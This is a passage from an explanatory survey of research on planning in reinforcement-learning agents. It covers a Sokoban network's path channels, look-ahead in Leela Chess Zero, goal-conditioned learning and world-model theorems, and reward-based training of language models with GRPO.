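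In the same study, when the agent gets no extra thinking time, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and ends up where it started. It loses 0.1 reward per step, but most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improves about 60% faster during them than at comparable moments outside them. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the experimenters replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. Circling is therefore a strategy. The agent gives up a little reward for time to improve its plan, because acting on a half-finished plan may push a box where the agent can't get it back. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking time, it pushed the first box onto a target about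 four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain how the weights of a DRC produce its plan. They found they could read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 20 mark the squares from which a box will move in one particular direction, 10 do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The paper calls these 59 *path channels*. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel at the next two.

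Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps ten to 50. The split matters when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the first one has happened, and then a short-term channel does.

To check that these channels hold the plan, the experimenters erased the channels' memory at every step by setting the stored values to zero and recomputing the channels from the current board. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37 channels. The groups differ in size, but erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

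The network starts building a route from both ends. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent. Other kernels then extend these pieces of route one square at a time. For a "right" channel, the forward kernel copies activation from each square to its right-hand neighbour, where a push to the right would put the box. The backward kernel works from the target and copies activation to the left, towards the squares the box would have to come from. Separate kernels pass activation from one direction's channels to another's, so a route can turn. Their weights are smaller, so a route usually goes straight until something blocks it.

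These kernels shift activation by exactly the distance that a push moves a box. The network therefore contains part of a world model, although model-free training never asked for one. (The next section discusses a theorem about when agents must contain such models.)

The network stops the extension by adding negative values to the path channels at walls, at targets and next to boxes. These values cancel the activation that spills over, which would otherwise extend routes through walls.

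Negative values also let the network abandon a bad route. In one 20-by-20 level, the fragment growing back from the target continues straight up at a junction, meets a wall, turns right and runs into a second wall. The negative value there spreads back along the fragment through the same kernels that built it, weakening it as far as the junction. The other branch, previously too weak to compete, then becomes active and joins the fragment growing from the box. When the experimenters made the value at the second wall positive, the route went straight through the wall. They ran a similar test on transitions from 512 levels where part of a route had faded next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the fading in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

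Finally, the routes compete. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, and the most active one suppresses the rest. In a level where a box can go either down and then right or right and then down, both routes are active at first, but within two steps only one remains active. Removing the kernels that connect the two directions leaves both routes active. Other kernels copy the box's route into the agent's channels, extend a path from the agent to the box, and select the next move.

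The main analysis covers a single trained network. Four others, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also had the same pattern of inhibition.

The researchers used this understanding to fix a failure on larger boards. The convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the final layers, which choose the action, accept only the training size, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe. The network could then solve the 20-by-20 level described above but failed on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions, because the activation faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 made the routes last longer, and the network solved the 40-by-40 level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop.)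 This worked on one kind of level, and on much larger boards the routes faded again.

### Planning or elaborate heuristics?

One could still doubt that this mechanism amounts to planning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which means generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search. They could not find any representation of how good each plan was. They also compared the DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm, and found that the DRC didn't need more thinking time on the levels where A* had to examine more positions.

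The 2025 analysis answers part of this doubt, since it found that the network represents alternative routes at the same time and has a mechanism that chooses between them. But the choice doesn't depend on each route's return. The experimenters built a level with routes of length 13 and 7, and started the network with each route already filled in up to two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, even though every step costs reward. When they left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. The network chooses whichever route connects first, which is normally the shortest because activation spreads at a steady rate.

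By Bush and colleagues' test, the DRC forms plans, acts on them, and evaluates them in a limited way. It rules out impossible routes and lets the others compete, whereas AlphaZero estimates how well each line of play will turn out. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is enough to make the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. They say the path channels resemble a value function that leaves out the penalty for each step.

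The network uses heuristics, such as a preference for straight lines, but conventional planners also need them to decide what to examine first. The results on larger boards are hard to reconcile with the claim that the network has *only* heuristics, in the sense of stored responses to familiar patterns. Strengthening the signal by a fifth would not help a network that had memorized what to do on small boards, but it would help one that extends routes step by step until the signal becomes too weak. Nobody knows how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, which it does to save walking. Moving the agent by one square can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

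### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for planning in a more complex game and a different kind of network. It studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, which follows AlphaZero's method and normally plays with tree search. The researchers removed the search and studied only the policy network, which chooses a move after processing the position once. This network is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and it handles each of the 64 squares as a language model handles a piece of text.

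Leela's developers trained this network to match how often an earlier version's tree search had visited each move, so it learned from a planner's output as well as from reward. Leela therefore shows that a network can absorb look-ahead into its weights, but it doesn't show that reward alone would have produced this ability.

From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each has one winning line, which begins with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered Leela's preferred move, then copied the resulting activations into the original run, one square at a time. Replacing the layer 10 activations for the square where the player's *second* move would land had an unusually large effect, on average enough to reduce a 50% probability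 for the correct first move to about 13%. Even the most influential ordinary square in each puzzle had less than a third of that effect on the log-odds.

They also found an attention head (a part of a transformer that passes information between positions) that carries information from this square back to the square of the first move. Setting one of its connections to zero did more damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. A simple probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network. The 92% figure applies to puzzles that Leela solves, and Leela may not look ahead at all in quieter positions.

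Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined later moves in the lines, the fifth and seventh counting both sides, which are the player's third and fourth. The square of the fifth move clearly affected the network's choice in many types of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh is weak, because a probe could predict its square only with low accuracy, though better than on an untrained network. In puzzles with two about equally good first moves, disrupting the later squares of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, so more than one line seems to influence the decision.

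Cruz acknowledges that these methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and the results offer some evidence for each. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found works mainly when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and it matters most when checkmate is near, which looks like a specialized pattern. But it also responds to the same pattern later in the line, which suggests a mechanism that the network reuses. No one has yet explained how Leela computes its future moves in as much detail as researchers have for Sokoban.

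Even when look-ahead works, it may not determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still there. The future squares still affected the output, and a probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy.

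The correct move in these puzzles usually begins a sacrifice, but Leela usually chooses a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues measured what each layer's preferred moves had in common and found that the late layers increasingly favour safety. When they altered the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

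When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93% of the visits on average. Training on those positions would have taught the network to play that move, so the training objective did not cause the mistakes. Leela seems to have learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games and applied it to these puzzles, where it fails. Assuming that the look-ahead controls the output would therefore lead to the wrong prediction, while judging the network only by its move would underestimate what it had computed.

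### Beyond boards and boxes

The DRC's design suits the method it learned, which is to spread a route from square to square. Its memory is a map of the board, its kernels reach one square in each direction, and it uses the same weights everywhere. A comparable network in Guez and colleagues' study, whose memory had no spatial layout, solved only 74% of the levels. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other architectures, or even a DRC in another game, may learn a different algorithm.

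Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network without memory. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influenced behaviour in a memoryless network, but most of their other findings did not carry over to it. Leela looks ahead without convolutions, although it too has a separate set of activations for each square. All these games have fixed rules, and the agent can see all or nearly all of the board. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

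The method of investigation also depends on the board, because the experimenter has to guess what a plan is made of before training a probe. Guessing correctly is hard even in Sokoban. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question from a paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote, but not the paper itself. On average, the agents rediscovered 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings. They did best at probing but never found that the network plans from both ends. Simpler AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings, partly because they started by choosing unsuitable things to probe for.

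The likely form of a plan is harder to guess in language models, though a later section returns to plans decoded from the maze-walking model. An agent that edits files or sends emails doesn't move through a maze, so researchers would first have to work out how its activations represent one step of a plan.

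## How can one agent be given many goals, and what must it know to reach them?

The Sokoban network can only solve Sokoban levels. To make it do something else, its designers would have to change the reward function and train it again. A *goal-conditioned policy* is more flexible, because it receives a description of the goal as an input. Researchers write it π(a|s, g), the probability of choosing action a in state s when the goal is g. The description can be a position on a map, a photograph of the desired scene or, for a language model, an instruction in words. Changing the description gives the agent a new task without changing any of its weights. (An agent may still end up pursuing something that its goal input doesn't mention, which a later section discusses.)

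### Value as closeness

Suppose the agent earns 1 on the step that reaches the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. If nothing in the world is random and the shortest route from s to g takes d steps, the highest possible value is

V*(s, g) = γᵈ⁻¹.

With γ = 0.9, the value is 1 from one step away, 0.81 from three steps away and 0.39 from ten. The value measures how close the goal is, so an agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value takes a shortest route. If actions can fail, the value also reflects the delays that failures cause.

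With many goals, the problem of finding a reward in the first place gets worse, because the agent needs some successes for each goal.

### Reusing failed attempts

*Relabelling*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 under the name hindsight experience replay, treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at the goal the agent did reach. Take an agent that stands at 0 on a number line and can move by +1 or −1. Its goal is 3, but it moves −1 three times and ends at −3. All its rewards are 0, so Q-learning learns nothing from the episode. The algorithm now makes a copy of the episode, changes the goal to −3 and works out the rewards again:

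| Step | Move | Reward, goal 3 | Reward, goal −3 | New estimate, goal −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −1 to −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | −2 to −3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last column uses the same settings as the earlier Q-learning table. Here the algorithm replays the copy from the last step to the first, so one pass changes all three estimates.

The agent also passed through −1 and −2, and the algorithm can use these as goals too. The three moves then provide six successful examples of getting from one number to another. If the agent uses a table, none of these examples help it reach 3. A neural network uses the same weights for all goals, so with enough examples on both sides it can learn that goals to the left require moves to the left.

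Relabelling works because the effect of a move doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to do. The algorithm needs a rule for deciding which goals a state satisfies, which is easy to write for positions and harder for "the kitchen is tidy". Relabelling can also teach the agent something false when outcomes depend on chance. If an agent buys lottery tickets and the algorithm relabels each episode with its actual result, then every example with the goal "win the lottery" contains a winning ticket. Unless the training data also include losing tickets with that goal, the agent will learn that buying a ticket is a reliable way to win.

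### Learning which states follow which actions

Contrastive methods learn closeness without any rewards. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, describe one such method. A network converts a state and an action into a vector φ(s, a), and another converts a possible future state f into a vector ψ(f). The product of the two vectors is a score for how well they match. Training takes a recorded state and action, picks a state from later in the same episode, usually a fairly near one, and raises its score relative to the scores of later states from other examples. In theory, the score approaches

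φ(s, a)·ψ(f) = log [p(f|s, a) / p(f)],

where p(f|s, a) is the discounted probability that f follows the action and p(f) is how common f is among future states in general. If moving left from 0 makes −3 twice as likely as usual, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the move makes no difference, the score is zero. A policy then learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal. As with relabelling, every episode teaches the agent something, because some state always comes next.

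In earlier experiments, an agent trained with this method explored effectively and learned several robotic manipulation skills, even though it was given only one distant goal and no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals. Bastankhah and colleagues set out to explain why. They first show that, if φ(s, a) equals the average vector of the states that follow, then choosing high-scoring actions amounts to maximizing a return whose reward at each step is ψ(s)·ψ(g). This reward measures how much the current state resembles the goal according to the network's own vectors.

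At the start of training, all states have nearly the same vector, so every place resembles the goal. To match actions with their futures, the network has to tell visited states apart. Whatever the vectors all share doesn't help, because it raises every score equally. Since the vectors have a fixed length, training removes the shared part to make room for the differences. The shared part was what made the states resemble the goal, so places the agent has visited now resemble the goal less, and it moves on to places it hasn't visited. When it reaches the goal, the goal becomes one of the future states for the steps that led there. Training then pulls the vectors along that path towards the goal's vector, and the agent follows the path again.

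The first half of this account rests on a proof, which assumes that the goal's vector stays fixed while the others change. Bastankhah and colleagues observed the second half in experiments but could not prove it. They also built a version without neural networks and tested it in a four-room maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They conclude that the exploration comes from compressing many states into short vectors and doesn't require a neural network. This agent gets no reward from the environment, but its training objective contains a signal that works like one. Unlike the novelty bonuses described earlier, this signal was not added to encourage exploration.

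### What an encoding has to keep

If an agent's goal is given as a photograph of a tidy desk, the photograph also includes irrelevant details, such as the light from the window. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) argues that an ideal encoding of a goal keeps enough information to choose the best actions and discards whatever makes no difference to reaching the goal. It proposes encoding a goal as the list of distances to it from every state. On a number line from −3 to 3, the goal 3 becomes (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0), and the goal −3 becomes (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6). An agent at 0 can compare the entries for its two neighbours and step towards the smaller one. Two photographs of the same desk in different light give the same list of distances, so the encoding leaves out the light. Park and colleagues prove that the list has both properties of an ideal encoding, provided each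 photograph is enough to identify the underlying state.

A complete list would be impossibly long in a large world. The practical method trains a value function that multiplies a vector for the state by a vector for the goal, and uses the goal's vector as the encoding. OGBench is a benchmark in which simulated robots learn to reach goals from fixed recordings. Across 13 OGBench tasks, agents trained with one standard algorithm succeeded 41% of the time with this encoding, 34% with raw goals and 35% with the best of four earlier encodings. Results varied by task, with success rising from 35% to 60% at arranging two cubes but falling from 47% to 31% at dribbling a football.

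Agents given raw images solved two camera-based puzzles 22% and 65% of the time, but every learned encoding scored zero on both. The network normally receives the current image and the goal image together, so it can compare them directly. Encoding the goal separately prevents this. When Park and colleagues made the raw-image agent process the two images separately, its success also fell to zero.

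An encoding can also preserve the value of a goal and still lose the information needed to act. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, study agents with two policies, one that chooses a nearby subgoal and one that carries it out. The encoding carries the subgoal from the first policy to the second. A common method learns it as part of the value function, with both the current state and the goal as inputs. But for an agent at 0, the goals 1 and −1 have the same value, since both are one step away. An encoding that keeps only this distance predicts the value perfectly, yet it is identical for two goals that require opposite moves. (The list of Park and colleagues avoids this problem because it also contains the distances from the agent's neighbours.)

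Hyeon and colleagues call an encoding Z *action-sufficient* if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0,

where A is the best action, G the goal and S the state. The left-hand side is the information about the best action that the goal would add for someone who already knows the state and the encoding. If 1 and −1 are equally likely goals, the distance-only encoding loses exactly one bit, and no amount of further training can recover it. Hyeon and colleagues therefore train the encoding together with the policy that carries out the subgoals, so that it keeps whatever helps predict good actions. Success rates rose on every task they tried:

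| Task | Encoding learned with the value function | Encoding learned with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Household scene | 56% | 78% |
| Cubes seen through a camera | 5% | 53% |

Raw subgoals, which lose no information, also performed poorly, with 23% success on three cubes, probably because the irrelevant detail makes them harder for the first policy to predict. The two-policy design has drawbacks too, since a simpler agent with a single policy solved the two-cube task 69% of the time.

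### Do better encodings improve performance?

These comparisons change both the information in the encoding and how the agent learns it. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (September 2026) separated the two by giving agents a perfect encoding. In a maze, a computer can calculate the exact number of steps between any two cells. They replaced the learned encoding of Park and colleagues with the exact distances from up to 256 landmarks to the goal, and left the rest of the training unchanged.

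In six of nine comparisons, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The exact encoding did better in two and worse in one. With one of the two learning algorithms, average success over five mazes was 48% with exact distances and 51% with learned ones.

Sakib and colleagues then deliberately damaged the perfect encoding. In a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, they added so much noise to the longer distances that the encoding tended to rank distant goals in reverse order. The success rate fell by only 6.4 percentage points with one algorithm and 5.1 with the other. Across all 16 kinds and levels of noise, success rates stayed within 7.6 points of those with the undamaged encoding. With five to eight training runs per setting, the experiment could have missed small effects, but it should have detected a large one.

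Changing the representation of the agent's own position made a much larger difference. Sakib and colleagues added 256 wave-like functions of the robot's coordinates to its observations, which gave the network more distinct inputs for nearby positions. Success in the large maze rose from 32% to 84%, although the functions added no new information.

This result is consistent with the findings of Hyeon and colleagues, who studied robot arms and encodings that had lost the direction of the goal. In a maze, the goal is a place, and even a badly distorted list of distances may be enough to identify it. Once the encoding identifies the goal, making its distances more accurate seems to help little, at least for agents that learn to navigate from coordinates.

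### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

An agent that can reach many different goals would seem to need a good idea of what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this intuition into a theorem. It makes four assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other.
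- The agent sees the whole state, and always makes the same choice when it has the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of at most n subgoals, such as "be in this state next" or "eventually take this action in that state", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of this probability, with an error of at most

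|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it, and then swings shut. The agent will push it ten times, and it can succeed in either of two ways. It can start by turning left, in which case the door must open at most k times, or by turning right, in which case the door must open more than k times. The first move therefore reveals which outcome the agent is betting on. These are the chances for different values of k:

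| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A competent agent turns right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. A perfect agent would switch between those two values only if the door's true probability were between about 0.645 and 0.741, so an observer can estimate that probability from the agent's first moves alone. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete world model.

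The agent doesn't have to be perfect. With δ = 0.2, it may choose an option only if that option is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. The worse option falls short at both k = 6 and k = 7, so the agent still switches in the same place. With δ = 0.5, it could switch one step too early or too late. More pushes make the estimate more precise. Ten pushes require a goal with 21 subgoals, and the formula limits the error for this door to 0.145 if the agent is perfect. With 1,000 pushes, the limit is about 0.015.

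Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, yet the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but it doesn't show that model-free training produces one, because these agents already had an explicit model and planned with it.

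### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the information in the policy as a whole, meaning the choices the agent would make for all these goals. The network need not contain a part that predicts the next state or use such predictions when it acts. A giant table listing the right response to every bet would satisfy the theorem, just as a table can play perfect noughts and crosses without looking ahead. Some disagreement about the result comes from the term "world model". Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use it for learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict the effects of actions, and that some also count policies as implicit models.

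The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. If it prefers one door to another, their chances of opening could be 90% and 20%, or 30% and 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind give no information about the size of any probability, because the same choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects.

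The theorem also doesn't apply directly to most of the agents described above. The maze robots receive one location at a time as their goal, and nobody trains them to bet on the results of ten attempts. The Sokoban network has only one task, so the theorem doesn't explain why it contains part of a world model. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Their result supports the claim that such agents cannot avoid learning how the world works. But designers need not build a model into the agent, since model-free training might put the same information into its weights. (The good regulator theorem, an older result that sounds similar, belongs to the later discussion of cybernetics.)

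### Random choices, hidden states and uneven abilities

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. If it chooses at random, the observer can look at which first move is more likely. This works only if δ is below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a fair coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and the observer learns nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that randomize. For the sticky door, with 1,000 pushes and δ = 0.2, the largest possible error is about 0.022, compared with 0.016 for an agent that doesn't.

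The other assumption is that the agent sees the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without it, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals have no deadline, so a blind agent that moves at random will eventually find the door and push it ten times. It needs knowledge only for its first move, when it places its bet. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, a perfect agent would need no knowledge of the hidden world. A related paper, *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), considers agents that aren't told which environment they are in, so they must hold their knowledge of it in memory.

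Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough if the agent doesn't randomize. The observer can ask it to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the sticky door, three openings in a row have a probability of 0.34 and a single failure has a probability of 0.3, so a perfect agent bets on the openings. Four openings in a row have a probability of only 0.24, so it bets on the failure instead. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

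The assumption that the agent is competent at *every* goal up to a given depth is harder to defend, because small shortfalls multiply over long tasks. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance of reaching each of 100 independent subgoals has only 37% of the best chance of reaching them all. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal cannot maintain any fixed δ < 1 as goals get longer. An observer of such an agent therefore cannot make the estimate arbitrarily precise by choosing longer goals. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) requires only good average performance over a set of tasks, but obtains only a partial world model.

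Lu, Wu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it. They ask the agent to choose between "exactly k successes" and "exactly k + 1". For the sticky door and ten pushes, a perfect agent switches at k = 7, which places the probability between 7/11 and 8/11 and gives an estimate of 0.68. In general, for δ below 1/2, the error is at most

1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ),

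where n is the number of attempts in this example. The first term shrinks faster than the original bound as n grows, but the second depends only on the agent's competence and the transition itself. With ten pushes and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.08. An agent can therefore have a reliable model of the door and a poor one of the rest of the building. To certify that it knows the door, however, the procedure compares its choices with the door's true probability, which the tester must already know.

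## What strategies do language models learn from reward?

A language model that follows instructions is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is given in words. Before any reinforcement learning, developers *pretrain* it on a huge collection of text, which teaches it to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. A pretrained model can already write proofs, programs and plans to some extent, because the text it learned from contains them. This makes it harder to tell how much of a strategy came from reward and how much from pretraining than it is with the Sokoban network, which began with random weights.

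### Rewarding the final answer

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and each action is a token. An episode is often one complete answer. An automated process called a *grader* then assigns the reward, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running tests on a program. The tokens along the way get no reward of their own, so any reasoning that ends in the right answer gets the same score.

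A common training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is a policy-gradient method that, as Çağatan and Zhao (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, compares several attempts at the same prompt and so needs no learned value function. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities.
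2. The grader gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, with both statistics taken over the group.
4. It makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. A correct answer gets more weight when fewer of the others are correct. Its advantage would be 2.65 if it were the only correct answer, but 0.38 if it were one of seven. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

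The algorithm also limits how far the model can move in one round. For each token, it maximizes

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A],

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token from a correct answer that started with a probability of 0.10 gets no further push once it reaches 0.12. Many developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

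### Longer reasoning and self-checking

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed a required format. On a 2024 math competition for strong American high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

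The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody rewarded length. It increasingly went back over its own steps and tried other approaches. In one answer, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started to re-evaluate its work. Checking is a strategy in the sense used here because it uses tokens now and helps only if it catches an error that would have spoiled the final answer. The Sokoban agent similarly gained time to think by moving in circles. The reward did not constrain how the model wrote its reasoning, which was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

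Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, questioned how much of this was new. They found that DeepSeek's pretrained model already produced moments of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. They also found a flaw in GRPO that can lengthen answers needlessly. The original algorithm divides each answer's update by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token is weighted by −0.0058 when the answer has 100 tokens, but by only −0.00058 when it has 1,000. Training thus discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy did not suffer. Some of the growth in reasoning length may therefore have come from the algorithm, though this wouldn't explain the gain in accuracy.

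### New strategies or more frequent old ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this doubt into a general claim in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

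Suppose a test has two problems. The pretrained model solves one 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Training has raised the average score on a single attempt from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

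Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their pretrained versions on one attempt, but the pretrained models usually caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one comparison on a 30-problem competition, the pretrained model solved every problem the trained one did, plus four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model find its existing solutions more reliably but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. By contrast, models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers did learn to solve problems that their original versions could not.

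One reply is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, since the answers in many maths competitions are whole numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained model still outperformed its pretrained version on recent competition problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The result depends on how well the judge recognizes bad reasoning, but it weakens the evidence from high values of k.

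Another reply is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed to solve however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, but on some maths tests the trained model did worse than the starting model when both had many attempts.

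The clearest evidence for new strategies comes from artificial tasks, in which experimenters know what the model has seen. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters and then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model learned a new way to combine operations it already knew, and could then chain more than two, including operations it had never practised combining. Rewarding it for single operations didn't produce this ability, and neither did training it to imitate correct solutions to the same two-step problems.

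A 2026 analysis helps to explain why both sides find supporting evidence. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified model that chooses among whole answers. Each answer y has a list of features φ(y), and a score that determines its probability. During training, the score changes at the rate

π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z)A(z)⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all other answers z, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how much z and y have in common. The first term contains the answer's own probability. If answers had nothing in common, a correct answer with a probability of one in a million would start growing 100,000 times more slowly than an equally good one with a probability of 10%. Training would then mostly amplify what the model already does. But the other term lets a rewarded answer lift similar ones, including ones the model has never written.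 Chained string operations share their parts, so success with two may make three more likely.

How much a real network gains in this way probably depends on what it learned beforehand and how difficult its training problems were. Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled both in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Training with reward extended what their models could do when the problems were just beyond their existing ability, but mainly improved reliability on problems they could already solve. Experiments on both sides used much smaller models and shorter training than the leading companies use, so the amplification measured in 2025 may be a poor guide to current systems.

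### Using tools and finishing long tasks

The same training works for an agent that uses tools. An episode then alternates between text the model writes, such as a command, and text the computer returns, such as an error message. Training usually adjusts only the probabilities of the model's own tokens, and the main reward may still come at the end of the episode.

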